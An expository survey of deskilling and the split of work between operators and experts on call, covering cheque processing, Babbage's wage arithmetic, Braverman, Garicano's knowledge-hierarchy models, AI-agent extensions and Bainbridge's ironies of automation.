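# Deskilling and the Division of Work Between Operators and Experts on Call

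## What deskilling means, and how work is divided between operators and experts

Deskilling is the loss of skill from work, or from the people who do it, when machines, software or written procedures take over part of the job. Sociologists have argued about it since the 1970s, and doctors and computer scientists now also use the word for what artificial intelligence may do to their own professions. Deskilling often comes with a division of work in which people with modest training use a tool to handle ordinary cases and a few experts deal with the rest.

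Cheque processing came to be divided among machines, operators and experts. Around 1950, American bank clerks sorted cheques by hand, balanced them against deposit slips with adding machines, posted them to accounts, and handled any problems. Then banks began printing account numbers in magnetic ink so that machines could do the sorting. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) describes a large bank called Cabot, which in 1994 added cameras and software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57 percent of them. When it failed, the image of the cheque went to a fast typist, who keyed the number if it was legible. If it wasn't, a slower colleague compared the figures with the amount in words. About 3 percent of cheques went upstairs to a separate department because they were overdrawn, stopped, forged, or large enough to need a signature check.

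The typist in this story is an *operator*, a worker who runs a system through its interface and written procedures, without training to judge cases the procedures do not cover. A cheque that the software reads correctly is a *routine case*, one that the tool or procedure handles correctly as written. An *exception* is a case that the tool or procedure does not handle correctly and that needs judgement. *Escalation* means passing a case from the operator or machine to an expert. In the purest form of this arrangement, the expert is an *expert on call*, someone with deep knowledge of the work who does no routine cases and whom others consult on exceptions.

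Cabot's upstairs clerks were only partly like experts on call. Cheques arrived without anyone telephoning them, whereas a plant operator with an unfamiliar fault might telephone an engineer. The clerks were also not experts at first. One verified signatures, another processed stop-payment orders, a third handled overdrafts, and 30 percent of the staff left each year. The bank had divided its exceptions into small routines, which worked badly for customers whose problems did not fit one. Someone short of cash might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. Each clerk saw a different part of this and followed the procedure for that part, so the customer could be wrongly charged two fees. A case can therefore satisfy every rule and still be an exception, and nobody escalates it because nobody can see that anything is wrong.

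Two measurements help in judging any such arrangement. *Span* is the number of operators one expert can support, which depends on how often exceptions come up and how long each takes. *Unassisted performance* is how well a person does the task without the tool. For a Cabot typist, this might be how quickly and accurately he or she could balance a bundle of paper cheques on an adding machine.

Traditionally, the more of a job someone could write down, the more of it a tool could take over. *Codified knowledge* is know-how written as rules, procedures or software. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how gained through practice that its holder cannot fully write down. As the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We do not know how to do many of the things we do." Cabot could teach its clerks the new computer system in a classroom, but managers upstairs found it hard to teach anyone to "see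 the whole picture". What tools can take over also changes over time. In 2002 the Boston Fed article listed steering a vehicle through traffic among the things no programmer could spell out, but programs have since learned to drive from examples.

### Four meanings of one word

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news article in the computing society magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses "deskilling" both for people losing abilities they no longer practise and for people with little training doing the same work for less money. These two changes are distinct and have different remedies.

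*Job deskilling* is a fall in the skill that a job requires, whoever holds it. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) uses "deskilling" in this sense, for cases where the work left to humans needs less skill than the original job did. *Skill decay* is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. It does most harm when an exception arises, which is the core of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about automation. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work the person would have learnt it from. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses "deskilling" only for decay and calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". It describes this as a risk mainly for trainees, who need progressively harder cases to learn from.

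*Mis-skilling* is learning the tool's errors. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe it as a flawed competency that looks like real learning. A trainee who learns to read X-rays alongside a program that misses one kind of fracture may come to miss it too, and feel perfectly competent. *AI as Teammate* cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than the no-explanation baseline, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. The students made these errors with the bad advice on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would repeat them without it, as mis-skilling would require.

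A job can be deskilled even if the people doing it keep their skills. Crowston and Bolici recount a 2022 experiment by Campero and colleagues, who asked 200 programmers to reproduce a web page, half of them with a language model that generated the code. The programmers with the model were about 30 percent faster. The researchers then gave the model to 50 people who were not programmers, and 95 percent of them finished in about the same time as the professionals. The programmers could still program as well as before, but this task, which was much smaller than a whole job, no longer required that skill. The reverse happened at a company whose accounting software had long carried out one process automatically. When the company moved to a less automated system, the accountants had to do the process themselves again but no longer had the skill.

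The distinction also matters when interpreting studies in which a tool helps novices more than experts. In one study of 5,179 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent overall and by 34 percent among novice and low-skilled agents, with little gain for the most experienced. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling, since an agent needs less skill to do well. That seems right about the job, but the agents themselves might have been learning from the suggestions or merely pasting them in. Only testing them without the assistant would show which.

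### Babbage, Taylor and Braverman

The economic reason for dividing work by skill is much older than the word "deskilling". Adam Smith had credited the division of labour with making workers more dexterous, saving the time lost in switching tasks, and encouraging the invention of machines. Charles Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, thought Smith had missed the most important cause of its advantage. An employer who splits a job into steps can buy only the skill each step needs, whereas a worker who does the whole job must be skilled enough for the hardest step and is paid at that rate even for the easier ones.

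Babbage calculated how much dividing the work saved in pin-making. Ten people, working one after another, took about 7.7 hours in total to make a pound of pins, for about 13 pence in wages. Women spent four of those hours fixing the heads, at 15 pence a day. The man who whitened the pins earned 72 pence a day and spent about six minutes on each pound. If he had made the whole pound himself, just as fast, his time would have cost about 46 pence, more than three and a half times as much. In general, if the steps take h₁, h₂, … hours at hourly wages w₁, w₂, …, the divided work costs h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …, while one all-round worker costs the total hours multiplied by the highest wage. Babbage concluded that separating off a step saves the most when it demands great skill and takes little time. Exceptions are often like this, so by the same calculation it is cheaper to keep an expert for them and have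 lower-paid workers do the rest. The calculation leaves out the cost of asking the expert, which the economist Luis Garicano later included in his model of the firm.

The principle worked for mental labour too. In the 1790s the French government wanted a huge set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, organised it like a pin factory. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent calculators turned these into numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty people, roughly ten for each calculator, did most of the arithmetic using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. This counts in favour of operators, although the mathematicians had arranged the work to leave them almost nothing to judge.

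Babbage also recorded, in passing, a case of never-skilling that came from specialisation and involved no machine. Watchmaking had 102 branches, according to evidence given to a House of Commons committee. A boy apprenticed to one branch learnt only that one, and the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, was the only worker who could work outside his own branch.

Splitting up a job is easier if the employer knows how it works, but employers often don't. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, started from this problem in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He observed that workers learned their trade from each other by word of mouth or by watching, that hardly anyone had codified it, and that foremen knew less of it than the workers under them. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge, reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae", and give each worker written instructions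 for the day. Planning would move to an office, where a different sort of person would do it.

Writing down what workers knew could take a lot of labour, as it did in Taylor's own trade. A machinist cutting metal on a lathe had to set about twelve variables, including the speed, the depth of cut and the angle of the tool. Over twenty-six years, Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, using more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions derived from the tests instead of relying on their own experience.

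That account of the lathe experiments comes from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974), the book that made deskilling a research subject. Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became a Marxist publisher, thought Taylor had stated plainly what employers in general were doing. In his terms, they separated the conception of work from its execution, so that a few people understood and planned the process and the rest carried out pieces of it. He thought this applied to offices as much as to factories, and that employers did it to control workers as well as to cut costs.

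Braverman addressed the objection that modern work contains more science than it used to, so its average skill must have risen. He replied that the average is a poor measure if engineers and managers are gaining skill while everyone else loses it. In Cabot's cheque department, for example, the number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53, and the share of staff with more than a high-school education rose, chiefly because the staff with that education were the managers. One of the new jobs consisted of removing staples and turning cheques to face the same way, and it paid about 5 percent less than the old all-round machine operators had earned.

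He also distrusted the categories. In the 1930s a US census official, Alba Edwards, moved everyone who tended a machine from the class of labourers to a new class of "operatives", whom people came to call semi-skilled. A truck driver then counted as semi-skilled, and a man who could harness and manage a team of horses as unskilled, so the spread of trucks appeared in the statistics as a rise in skill. The criticism is a good one, but if the labels are unreliable, they cannot establish a general decline in skill either.

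### The upgrading reply

Others argued that the same technology improves jobs, because computers mostly enter work that is already routine and take away its dullest part, leaving people with more of the thinking. Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, compared the two positions and found the evidence patchy and contradictory. Many case studies described office jobs that computers had fragmented, and others described jobs that computers had enlarged. Attewell's own study of insurance found both deskilling and upgrading, but more upgrading. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised Braverman's thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. The direction can also change over time. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, a study of the American communications industry, found upgrading between 1950 and 1980 and the beginnings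 of deskilling afterwards.

Cabot, a bank, narrowed jobs on one floor and broadened them on another. Downstairs, managers followed the equipment vendor's template and split the operator's job into several narrower ones. Not all of these were worse, since the people who traced imbalances on screen earned about 10 percent more than before. Upstairs, managers asked the clerks what was wrong with their jobs, then gave each clerk 80 hours of training and responsibility for every kind of exception on a set of accounts. The staff needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before the cameras were in use, and was down to 470 one year after they arrived. So the technology did not determine how the work was divided, at least in the short run. The better jobs upstairs went to fewer people, and almost all of the 180 posts that disappeared had belonged to high-school graduates.

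No single kind of evidence can show how well the division of work between operators and experts performs. Theory, such as Babbage's sum, can show when dividing the work pays if certain assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. Records of jobs and wages cover whole economies, but they don't measure what the person in the job could do without the tool, and they have problems like the truck driver's. Observers in a workplace can see how people handle an exception, but the workplaces usually aren't chosen to be representative, which was Attewell and Rule's main complaint about the case studies. A trial that gives a tool to some workers and not to others can show that the tool caused a difference, but mostly on routine cases, because exceptions are rare. It will reveal skill decay only if it runs long enough and the tool is then taken away. Accident reports reconstruct real exceptions in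 detail, but investigators write them after failures, so they don't show how often the same arrangement worked. By 2025, the literature on AI and medical skill contained much more argument than measurement. Of the 22 works in the systematic review by Natali and colleagues, six were interview studies and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

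## Economic models of why routine workers and experts are separated

Workers in Babbage's pin factory could pass each pin along because they knew which step came next. In repair work, medicine or customer support, people often can't tell who can solve a case until someone has tried. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Garicano modeled this difficulty. He showed that when it is hard to find the right person, it is efficient to teach the common problems to the people who do the work and the rare ones to specialists they can ask.

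### Who learns what

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) set out the model in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the research that grew from it. A worker spends one unit of time on a task and meets one problem while doing it. If the worker can solve the problem, the task yields one unit of output. Otherwise it yields nothing. Some problems are more common than others, but each costs the same amount, c, to learn to solve. Someone working alone learns to solve the most common problems first and stops when the next one is too rare to justify the cost of learning. If f(z) is how often problem z comes up, the worker stops at z*, where f(z*) = c.

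Now suppose that workers can ask each other for help. Each question takes a fraction h of a unit of the helper's time, even if the helper doesn't know the answer, because it takes time to find that out. Garicano assumes h is less than 1, so explaining a solution takes less time than doing the whole task. The person asking loses no time.

In these models, operators should learn the most common problems and specialists the rarer ones, because operators then need help less often. Suppose operators can solve a problem that comes up once in a hundred tasks, and specialists can solve another that comes up ten times. Operators then have to ask about the second problem ten times in every hundred tasks. If the two groups swap this knowledge, the firm solves the same problems at the same training cost, but operators ask only once. The firm can gain from such a swap whenever specialists know a more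 common problem than one that operators know. Specialists stop producing anything themselves and spend all their time answering questions. A smaller group above them may handle problems that are rarer still.

In this basic version, the two groups' knowledge does not overlap, so the experts never learn the routine work. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, assume instead that everyone must learn the common problems before the rare ones. In their model, experts know everything the operators know and more, which is closer to how most doctors and engineers train.

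The result depends on problems being hard to label. If operators could immediately identify the type of problem, they could send it straight to the right specialist without needing a general expert to sort it out. Cabot, the bank, first divided its exceptions by type, but this failed customers whose problems needed more than one clerk.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that the same division of work arises whether the expert is the operator's boss or an outside consultant paid for advice. It also arises if operators sell the cases they can't solve to experts, as some lawyers do for a referral fee.

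### How many operators one expert can support

The span follows from the expert's time. Suppose operators solve a share q of their problems and ask about the rest. In one unit of time, n operators meet n problems and ask n(1 − q) questions. Answering these takes the expert hn(1 − q) units of time. The expert has one unit to give, so hn(1 − q) = 1, and therefore

n = 1 / (h(1 − q)).

At a hypothetical help desk, an operator spends an hour on each problem and the expert takes 12 minutes to answer a question, so h = 0.2. If operators solve 80 percent of problems, 25 of them ask five questions an hour, which fills the expert's time. If a tool raises the share to 95 percent and questions still take 12 minutes, one expert can support 100 operators. But the questions that disappear are likely to be the easier ones. If those that remain take half an hour each, h rises to 0.5 and one expert can support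 only 40 operators. If they take 48 minutes each, the number falls back to 25 and the tool saves no expert time.

A firm with 1,000 operators would need 40 experts before the tool. Afterwards, it would need 10 if the questions stay equally hard and 25 if they get harder. In that second case, a firm that plans for 10 based on how long the old questions took will be 15 experts short. The experts it keeps are as busy as before.

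A high span also makes the arrangement more fragile. If something changes in the outside world and the tool at the help desk with 100 operators solves only 90 percent of problems instead of 95, the operators will ask ten questions an hour, which will take the expert two hours to answer. Before the tool, with 25 operators, a drop of the same size from 80 to 75 percent would have raised the expert's work to only 75 minutes per hour. These figures are averages, and in practice questions arrive in bunches and operators queue, a complication that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg set aside.

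The formula has some empirical support. If better operators ask for help less often, an expert can lead more of them, and the best experts should end up with the best operators and the largest teams. The Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey cites a study by Garicano and Hubbard that found this pattern in American law firms.

### Cheaper advice and cheaper knowledge

Two kinds of technology make it easier to divide work this way, but they have opposite effects on what operators need to know. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg distinguish technology that makes it easier to ask someone, such as email and mobile phones, from technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire, such as searchable databases.

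A firm should teach its operators to solve another kind of problem only if the training costs less than the expert time it saves. Suppose the firm has 100 operators who each do one task an hour, and the problem comes up once in a hundred tasks, so operators ask an expert about it once an hour. If each answer takes twelve minutes, the training saves twelve minutes of expert time an hour. If a video link then cuts each answer to six minutes, the training saves half as much and may no longer be worth doing. Cheaper communication therefore leads operators to learn less and ask more, which deskills their jobs even though no machine does any of the work.

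In the model, this makes operators' wages more equal and widens the gap between them and the top experts. In their later survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg offer it as an explanation of American wages since the late 1980s, when the gap between top and middle pay widened and the gap between middle and bottom pay narrowed slightly. People who just miss becoming experts lose the most, because the best experts can now reach everyone and a fairly good operator is worth little more than a weak one. Other economists attribute the same pattern to the automation of routine mid-wage jobs, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg see the two explanations as compatible.

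Making knowledge easier to acquire has the opposite effect. Operators learn to solve more kinds of problems, so they ask for help less often. On this account, a good database makes operators more knowledgeable and also lets each expert support more of them.

However, "knowledge" in the model means the share of problems that someone can solve at work, regardless of where the answer comes from. A technician who looks up every fault on a screen counts as more knowledgeable than one who remembers how to fix half of them. The first technician's unassisted performance could decline without affecting this measure.

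### AI that advises and AI that works alone

A program trained on examples can pick up something like tacit knowledge, and a firm can run as many copies as it has computers for. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add such programs to Garicano's model. People in their version differ in the share of problems they can solve, and a firm has operators and at most one layer of experts above them. They quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, on what the upper layer does: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." AI adds many agents that all solve the same share of problems. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so human time is the scarce resource.

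They vary the AI's autonomy and ability. Autonomous AI can do the routine work and give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. Basic AI solves about as many problems as someone who was an operator before AI existed, and advanced AI solves about as many as someone who was an expert.

With basic autonomous AI, the agents become the best operators, and the most able experts switch to supervising them. The most capable human operators are promoted to answer questions from the people still doing routine work. Those people solve fewer problems because their new advisers know less than the old ones. Ide and Talamàs mention, as an anecdotal example, a study of investment banking in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do.

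Advanced autonomous AI moves people the other way. The least knowledgeable operators ask an AI agent for help, and the weakest experts go back to routine work. The remaining experts have larger teams than before.

If AI can only advise, people do all the routine work. The least knowledgeable operators consult the AI. More knowledgeable ones still consult a person, because in this version of the model a firm can escalate a problem only once, and someone who knows nearly as much as the AI would seldom get a useful answer from it.

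Ide and Talamàs draw their charts for an economy where knowledge is spread evenly, h is 0.5, basic AI solves 42.5 percent of problems and advanced AI solves 85 percent. With those values, their wage equations give the following incomes, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| | Someone who can solve nothing alone | Someone who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
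| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

At either level of AI ability, the least knowledgeable workers do better if the AI only advises, and the most knowledgeable do better if it is autonomous. An autonomous agent could earn money working alone, so a firm that wants its advice must pay what it would have earned. An agent that can only advise has no other use, so its price falls to zero when computing is plentiful, and the operators keep the whole benefit. The top experts benefit from supervising autonomous AI as cheap labour, whereas advisory AI does none of their routine work and competes with them at giving advice.

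People with a middling level of knowledge can lose even when the least and most knowledgeable gain. Anyone who solves exactly as many problems as an autonomous AI always earns less than before. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people also lose if AI can solve every problem.

In the customer-support study described earlier, the AI assistant advised workers and helped novices most. The model predicts this equalising effect for AI that gives advice, but the effect may not carry over to AI that answers customers itself.

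If an AI agent's failures do no harm, total output is always higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only advise. An autonomous agent can also give advice, so a firm can still do everything it could with an adviser. A ban on autonomy leaves computers idle that could have solved at least some problems. But this doesn't show that a hospital or a power station, where failures can do harm, would do better by letting AI work alone.

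### When people and machines know different things

In the models so far, whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. This doesn't describe people and current AI well, since each fails at problems the other solves easily. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore gives people and machines different strengths. Machines try each problem first and refer the ones they can't solve to a person. A referred problem takes the person as long as a fresh one, so referral is worthwhile only if the referred problems suit that person better than fresh ones.

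One of their proofs uses an example with 100 problems. Both the person and the machine can solve 10, only the machine can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. Working alone, the person would solve 30 percent of the problems. If the machine goes first, it refers the 60 it can't solve to the person, who solves 20 of them, or 33 percent. The person's success rate rises because the machine removes 30 problems the person couldn't have solved and only 10 that the person could have.

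Suppose the machine now improves at the things people are good at, and learns to solve 5 of the person's 20 problems and 20 of the 40 that neither could solve before. It refers only 35 problems, and the person solves 15 of them, or 43 percent. Fewer problems now need a person, but an hour of a person's time produces more, and in the model people earn more. If the machine had mostly learnt to solve problems that people were already solving, their success rate and pay would have fallen.

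The effect on wages depends on whether the person and the machine can combine their knowledge. They might solve some of the 40 problems that neither can solve alone if the machine did the part it was good at and the person did the rest. If they can always divide the work this way, progress in the machine's weak areas only takes away work that people were doing usefully, and wages fall. The same progress can raise wages if the hand-over between them is poor.

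This complicates a common way of measuring what people contribute, which compares the results of people working with AI to those of AI alone, over all cases. In the example, the gap between the two shrinks from 20 problems in a hundred to 15 just as the expert's time becomes more productive. A manager who looked only at the gap might cut the number of experts at the wrong moment. The relevant measure is how often experts succeed on the cases that reach them.

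### What the models leave out

In all these models, operators and machines detect their own failures. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write that someone facing a problem she can't solve "only knows that she does not know the solution". In practice, though, exceptions can look routine, as they did to Cabot's clerks.

The worse operators are at noticing exceptions, the larger the span seems and the fewer experts the firm appears to need. Let m be the share of problems that operators get wrong without noticing. They ask about only 1 − q − m of their problems, so one expert seems able to support 1/(h(1 − q − m)) operators. With h = 0.2, q = 0.95 and m = 0.02, that is 167 operators instead of 100. But those 167 operators produce about three wrong results an hour that no expert sees, so a firm that judges its staffing by how busy the experts are would mistake the larger span for an improvement.

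The same thing can happen when the operator is an AI agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes agents that can escalate tasks to a more senior agent. As the share of confident wrong answers grew, accuracy fell and the agents escalated less often, when they should have escalated more.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the skill of asking. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each. An agent could recover a detail by asking a simulated colleague the right question. With all the details supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved between 86 and 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, the best solved fewer than 40 percent, and the results on the programming tasks were much worse. The colleague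 always had the answer and gave it without delay, so the failures came mostly from not asking, or not asking the right thing. Better models have appeared since, and the researchers also found that training improved a smaller model's judgement about when to ask. Still, an agent can be very good at a job but poor at recognising when it lacks something the job requires, and Garicano's q measures only how good it is at the job.

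The models treat unnoticed errors as nearly harmless, because a failed task yields nothing but doesn't destroy anything either. Suppose instead that each unnoticed error does as much damage as fifty solved problems do good. A tool that raised q from 0.80 to 0.95 would then do far more harm than good if it also hid two exceptions in every hundred (m = 0.02). The damage would average 1 unit per problem, which is more than the 0.95 that the operators produce by solving problems correctly.

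The harm a problem can cause also affects who should learn about it. Garicano's model of knowledge exchange ranks problems only by how often they come up, so operators never learn about rare ones. If a rare problem can kill someone, it may be worth teaching every operator to recognise it, even though only the expert can deal with it. Recognising a problem usually takes much less training than solving it, but the models don't treat the two separately. They also leave out the harm that can occur while the expert thinks, for example when a patient has stopped breathing.

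Ide and Talamàs assume that every AI agent has the same knowledge. This is realistic, since firms run many copies of one program, but it creates a safety risk. Among a hundred human operators, a few may notice an exception that the others miss and tell them about it, whereas a hundred copies of one program are more likely to all miss it. If the copies do notice it, they may all escalate at once to an expert whose firm has planned for five questions an hour.

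The last assumption, that people neither learn from routine work nor forget what they know, causes problems more slowly. Ide and Talamàs treat people's knowledge as fixed, while in Garicano's model people buy knowledge through training and then keep it. If experts lose skill over time, they solve fewer of the questions that reach them and take longer over each one. A rise in h from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the span from 100 to 40 whether the questions have become harder or the expert has become slower.

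Ide and Talamàs point out an economic force in the opposite direction. When AI takes over the problems people could already solve, extra knowledge can become more valuable for the remaining referrals, which gives people a stronger reason to study. But they also need cases to learn from, and AI now handles most of them.

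## Theories of how expertise is kept or lost once routine work is automated

By the early 1980s, computers did much of the routine work of running chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, while people stood by in case something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement tends to leave those people less able to step in, because the routine work had kept them ready. Economists have since asked how skill passes between generations of workers, and when a firm would pay to preserve it.

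### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge began by observing that designers automate whatever tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". People therefore handle the exceptions. The firms in Garicano's model deliberately divide work in much the same way, but this does no harm there because experts in the model never lose knowledge.

Operators lose skills they stop using. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Someone who has spent years watching a computer do this loses the feel for timing and controls the plant like a beginner again. Diagnosis suffers too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. When the computer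 needs help, something is probably wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work, so the person taking over needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

Whoever takes over must also know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time, and an expert on call may not be in the building.

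Watching the machine is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

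Telling the operator to call someone more experienced does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge pointed out, the supervisor will also be unable to take over without having practised.

She also reported a concern about later generations of operators. Former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants, using skills they had learnt before the computers came. Those skills were at risk of decay, and later operators would never have had the chance to learn them, a problem known as never-skilling. A firm could see years of good performance and conclude that its staff needed no practice, even though that performance relied on skills that it had stopped replacing.

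*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons mostly from earlier studies, and Bainbridge did not measure how fast skills fade. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted about 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper by late 2016, which shows its influence more than its accuracy. Strauch also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. This result supports the point about monitoring, but the experiment did not test what happens to skill over years.

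Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for working out what is happening. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs operators to step in, may need the most spending on training.

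### Who novices learn from

The supply of experts also depends on whom beginners work for. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this for tacit knowledge, which beginners pick up by working beside someone who has it.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs one project with N units of routine work. Machines do I units, and novices do the other N − I, one unit each. A novice acquires the same skill as the expert he or she worked for.

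Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings. They can't borrow the money because a lender can neither check what tacit knowledge someone has acquired nor repossess it. Instead, they accept low wages. Wages can't fall below zero, however, so more novices want to work for the best experts than there are places. Ide compares this to the long hours that junior bankers and lawyers accept for the chance to work with leading practitioners.

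The economy grows because good experts pass their skill on to more than one novice each, while the weakest experts attract none. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Ide's charts use N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. With these values, each working expert has 1.7 novices. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the top 59 percent of experts have any, and output grows by 30 percent a generation. If machines twice as productive as novices take over another 0.5 units of work in each project, the best experts need only 1.2 novices each. The novices they no longer hire go to weaker experts, so the top 83 percent now have some. Ide's equations imply that output immediately rises by 68 percent, partly because machines do the work better and partly because more experts can run projects. But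 growth falls to about 10 percent a generation, and by the third generation output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines.

In Ide's model, growth slows because novices learn from worse teachers, even if they lose no hands-on practice. Every novice has a job throughout, so counting entry-level jobs would not reveal the problem. The more familiar worry is that novices lose hands-on practice, as trainee surgeons did in Matthew Beane's field study.

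The best experts automate too much because nobody pays them for the future income their trainees would have earned. If novices could borrow, some could pay experts enough to train them instead of automating the work. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight one gives to later generations.

The result can reverse if machines save experts enough supervision time for each to run more projects, because each expert may then end up with more novices in total. This requires machines that are much better than novices, and projects where the novices' work doesn't set the pace of supervision. Technology that creates new work for novices also raises growth. Automating tasks that teach nothing, such as photocopying, doesn't harm learning. Ide reads early evidence of weaker entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI as closer to the harmful case, but that evidence doesn't show whom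 the affected juniors went on to work for.

There is better evidence that first jobs matter. Ide cites a study by Oyer of new economists who entered a weak academic job market. They started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research output remained lower. Emanuel and colleagues found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Neither study involved automation. The model also oversimplifies teaching, since a real expert with 1.2 novices might teach each of them more than an expert with 1.7.

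Automation can also erode knowledge that no single firm controls. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026), in Ide's summary, show how AI agents can reduce the stock of public knowledge by replacing people's own effort to learn. For instance, a programmer who works out a strange fault and posts the answer online helps strangers for years, but one who has an agent fix it may post nothing. Because nobody was paying for the post, people overlook its loss when weighing the drawbacks of using the agent.

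### Whether apprenticeship still pays

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have a reason not to teach skills workers can take elsewhere, since a rival can hire the workers once they are trained. *The AI Becker problem*, from Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which helps pay for the training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm could lose that income.

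Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when apprenticeship remains profitable. The apprentice can't pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the master teaches slowly and profits from the apprentice's work in the meantime. AI leaves the master with less to offer, since apprentices have no reason to work for knowledge that AI already supplies. But AI can also make trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. Rayo described these opposing effects to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "a race between the two".

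In a revised version of *Training in the Age of AI*, AI's effect on apprenticeship depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeship is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the novice who just beats AI produces work worth 100 an hour, a graduate must produce at least 272 for apprenticeship to stay as profitable. If AI improves until the novice needs to produce 150 to beat it, the graduate must produce at least 408.

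Below the threshold, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeship altogether. But because the threshold is about profit, an apprenticeship can survive without preparing anyone for the cases AI gets wrong. A graduate could produce a great deal with AI and still perform poorly without it.

### Paying for practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat practice as something a firm buys. In their model, an AI does a job better than the worker but fails with probability π. The firm chooses h, the share of the workflow that goes through the worker anyway. This lowers output today, but the worker may be more useful the next time the AI fails. Skill erodes at a rate γ when the worker leaves the job to the AI and grows at a rate φ when the worker stays involved. It holds steady when

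h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in their charts. With those values, someone working beside an AI that fails 45 percent of the time must stay involved in 57 percent of the work to keep the same level of skill. That share rises to 86 percent if the AI fails 10 percent of the time. If the AI fails 1 percent of the time, the share is 98 percent, and the firm gains little from the AI.

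This agrees with Bainbridge's conclusion about successful automation, but it depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn most from an AI that usually works and sometimes fails, so they learn little from a very reliable one. In one alternative they consider, workers learn from their involvement whenever the AI is working, even if it never fails. The share needed is then γ/(φ + γ), or 38 percent, however reliable the AI becomes.

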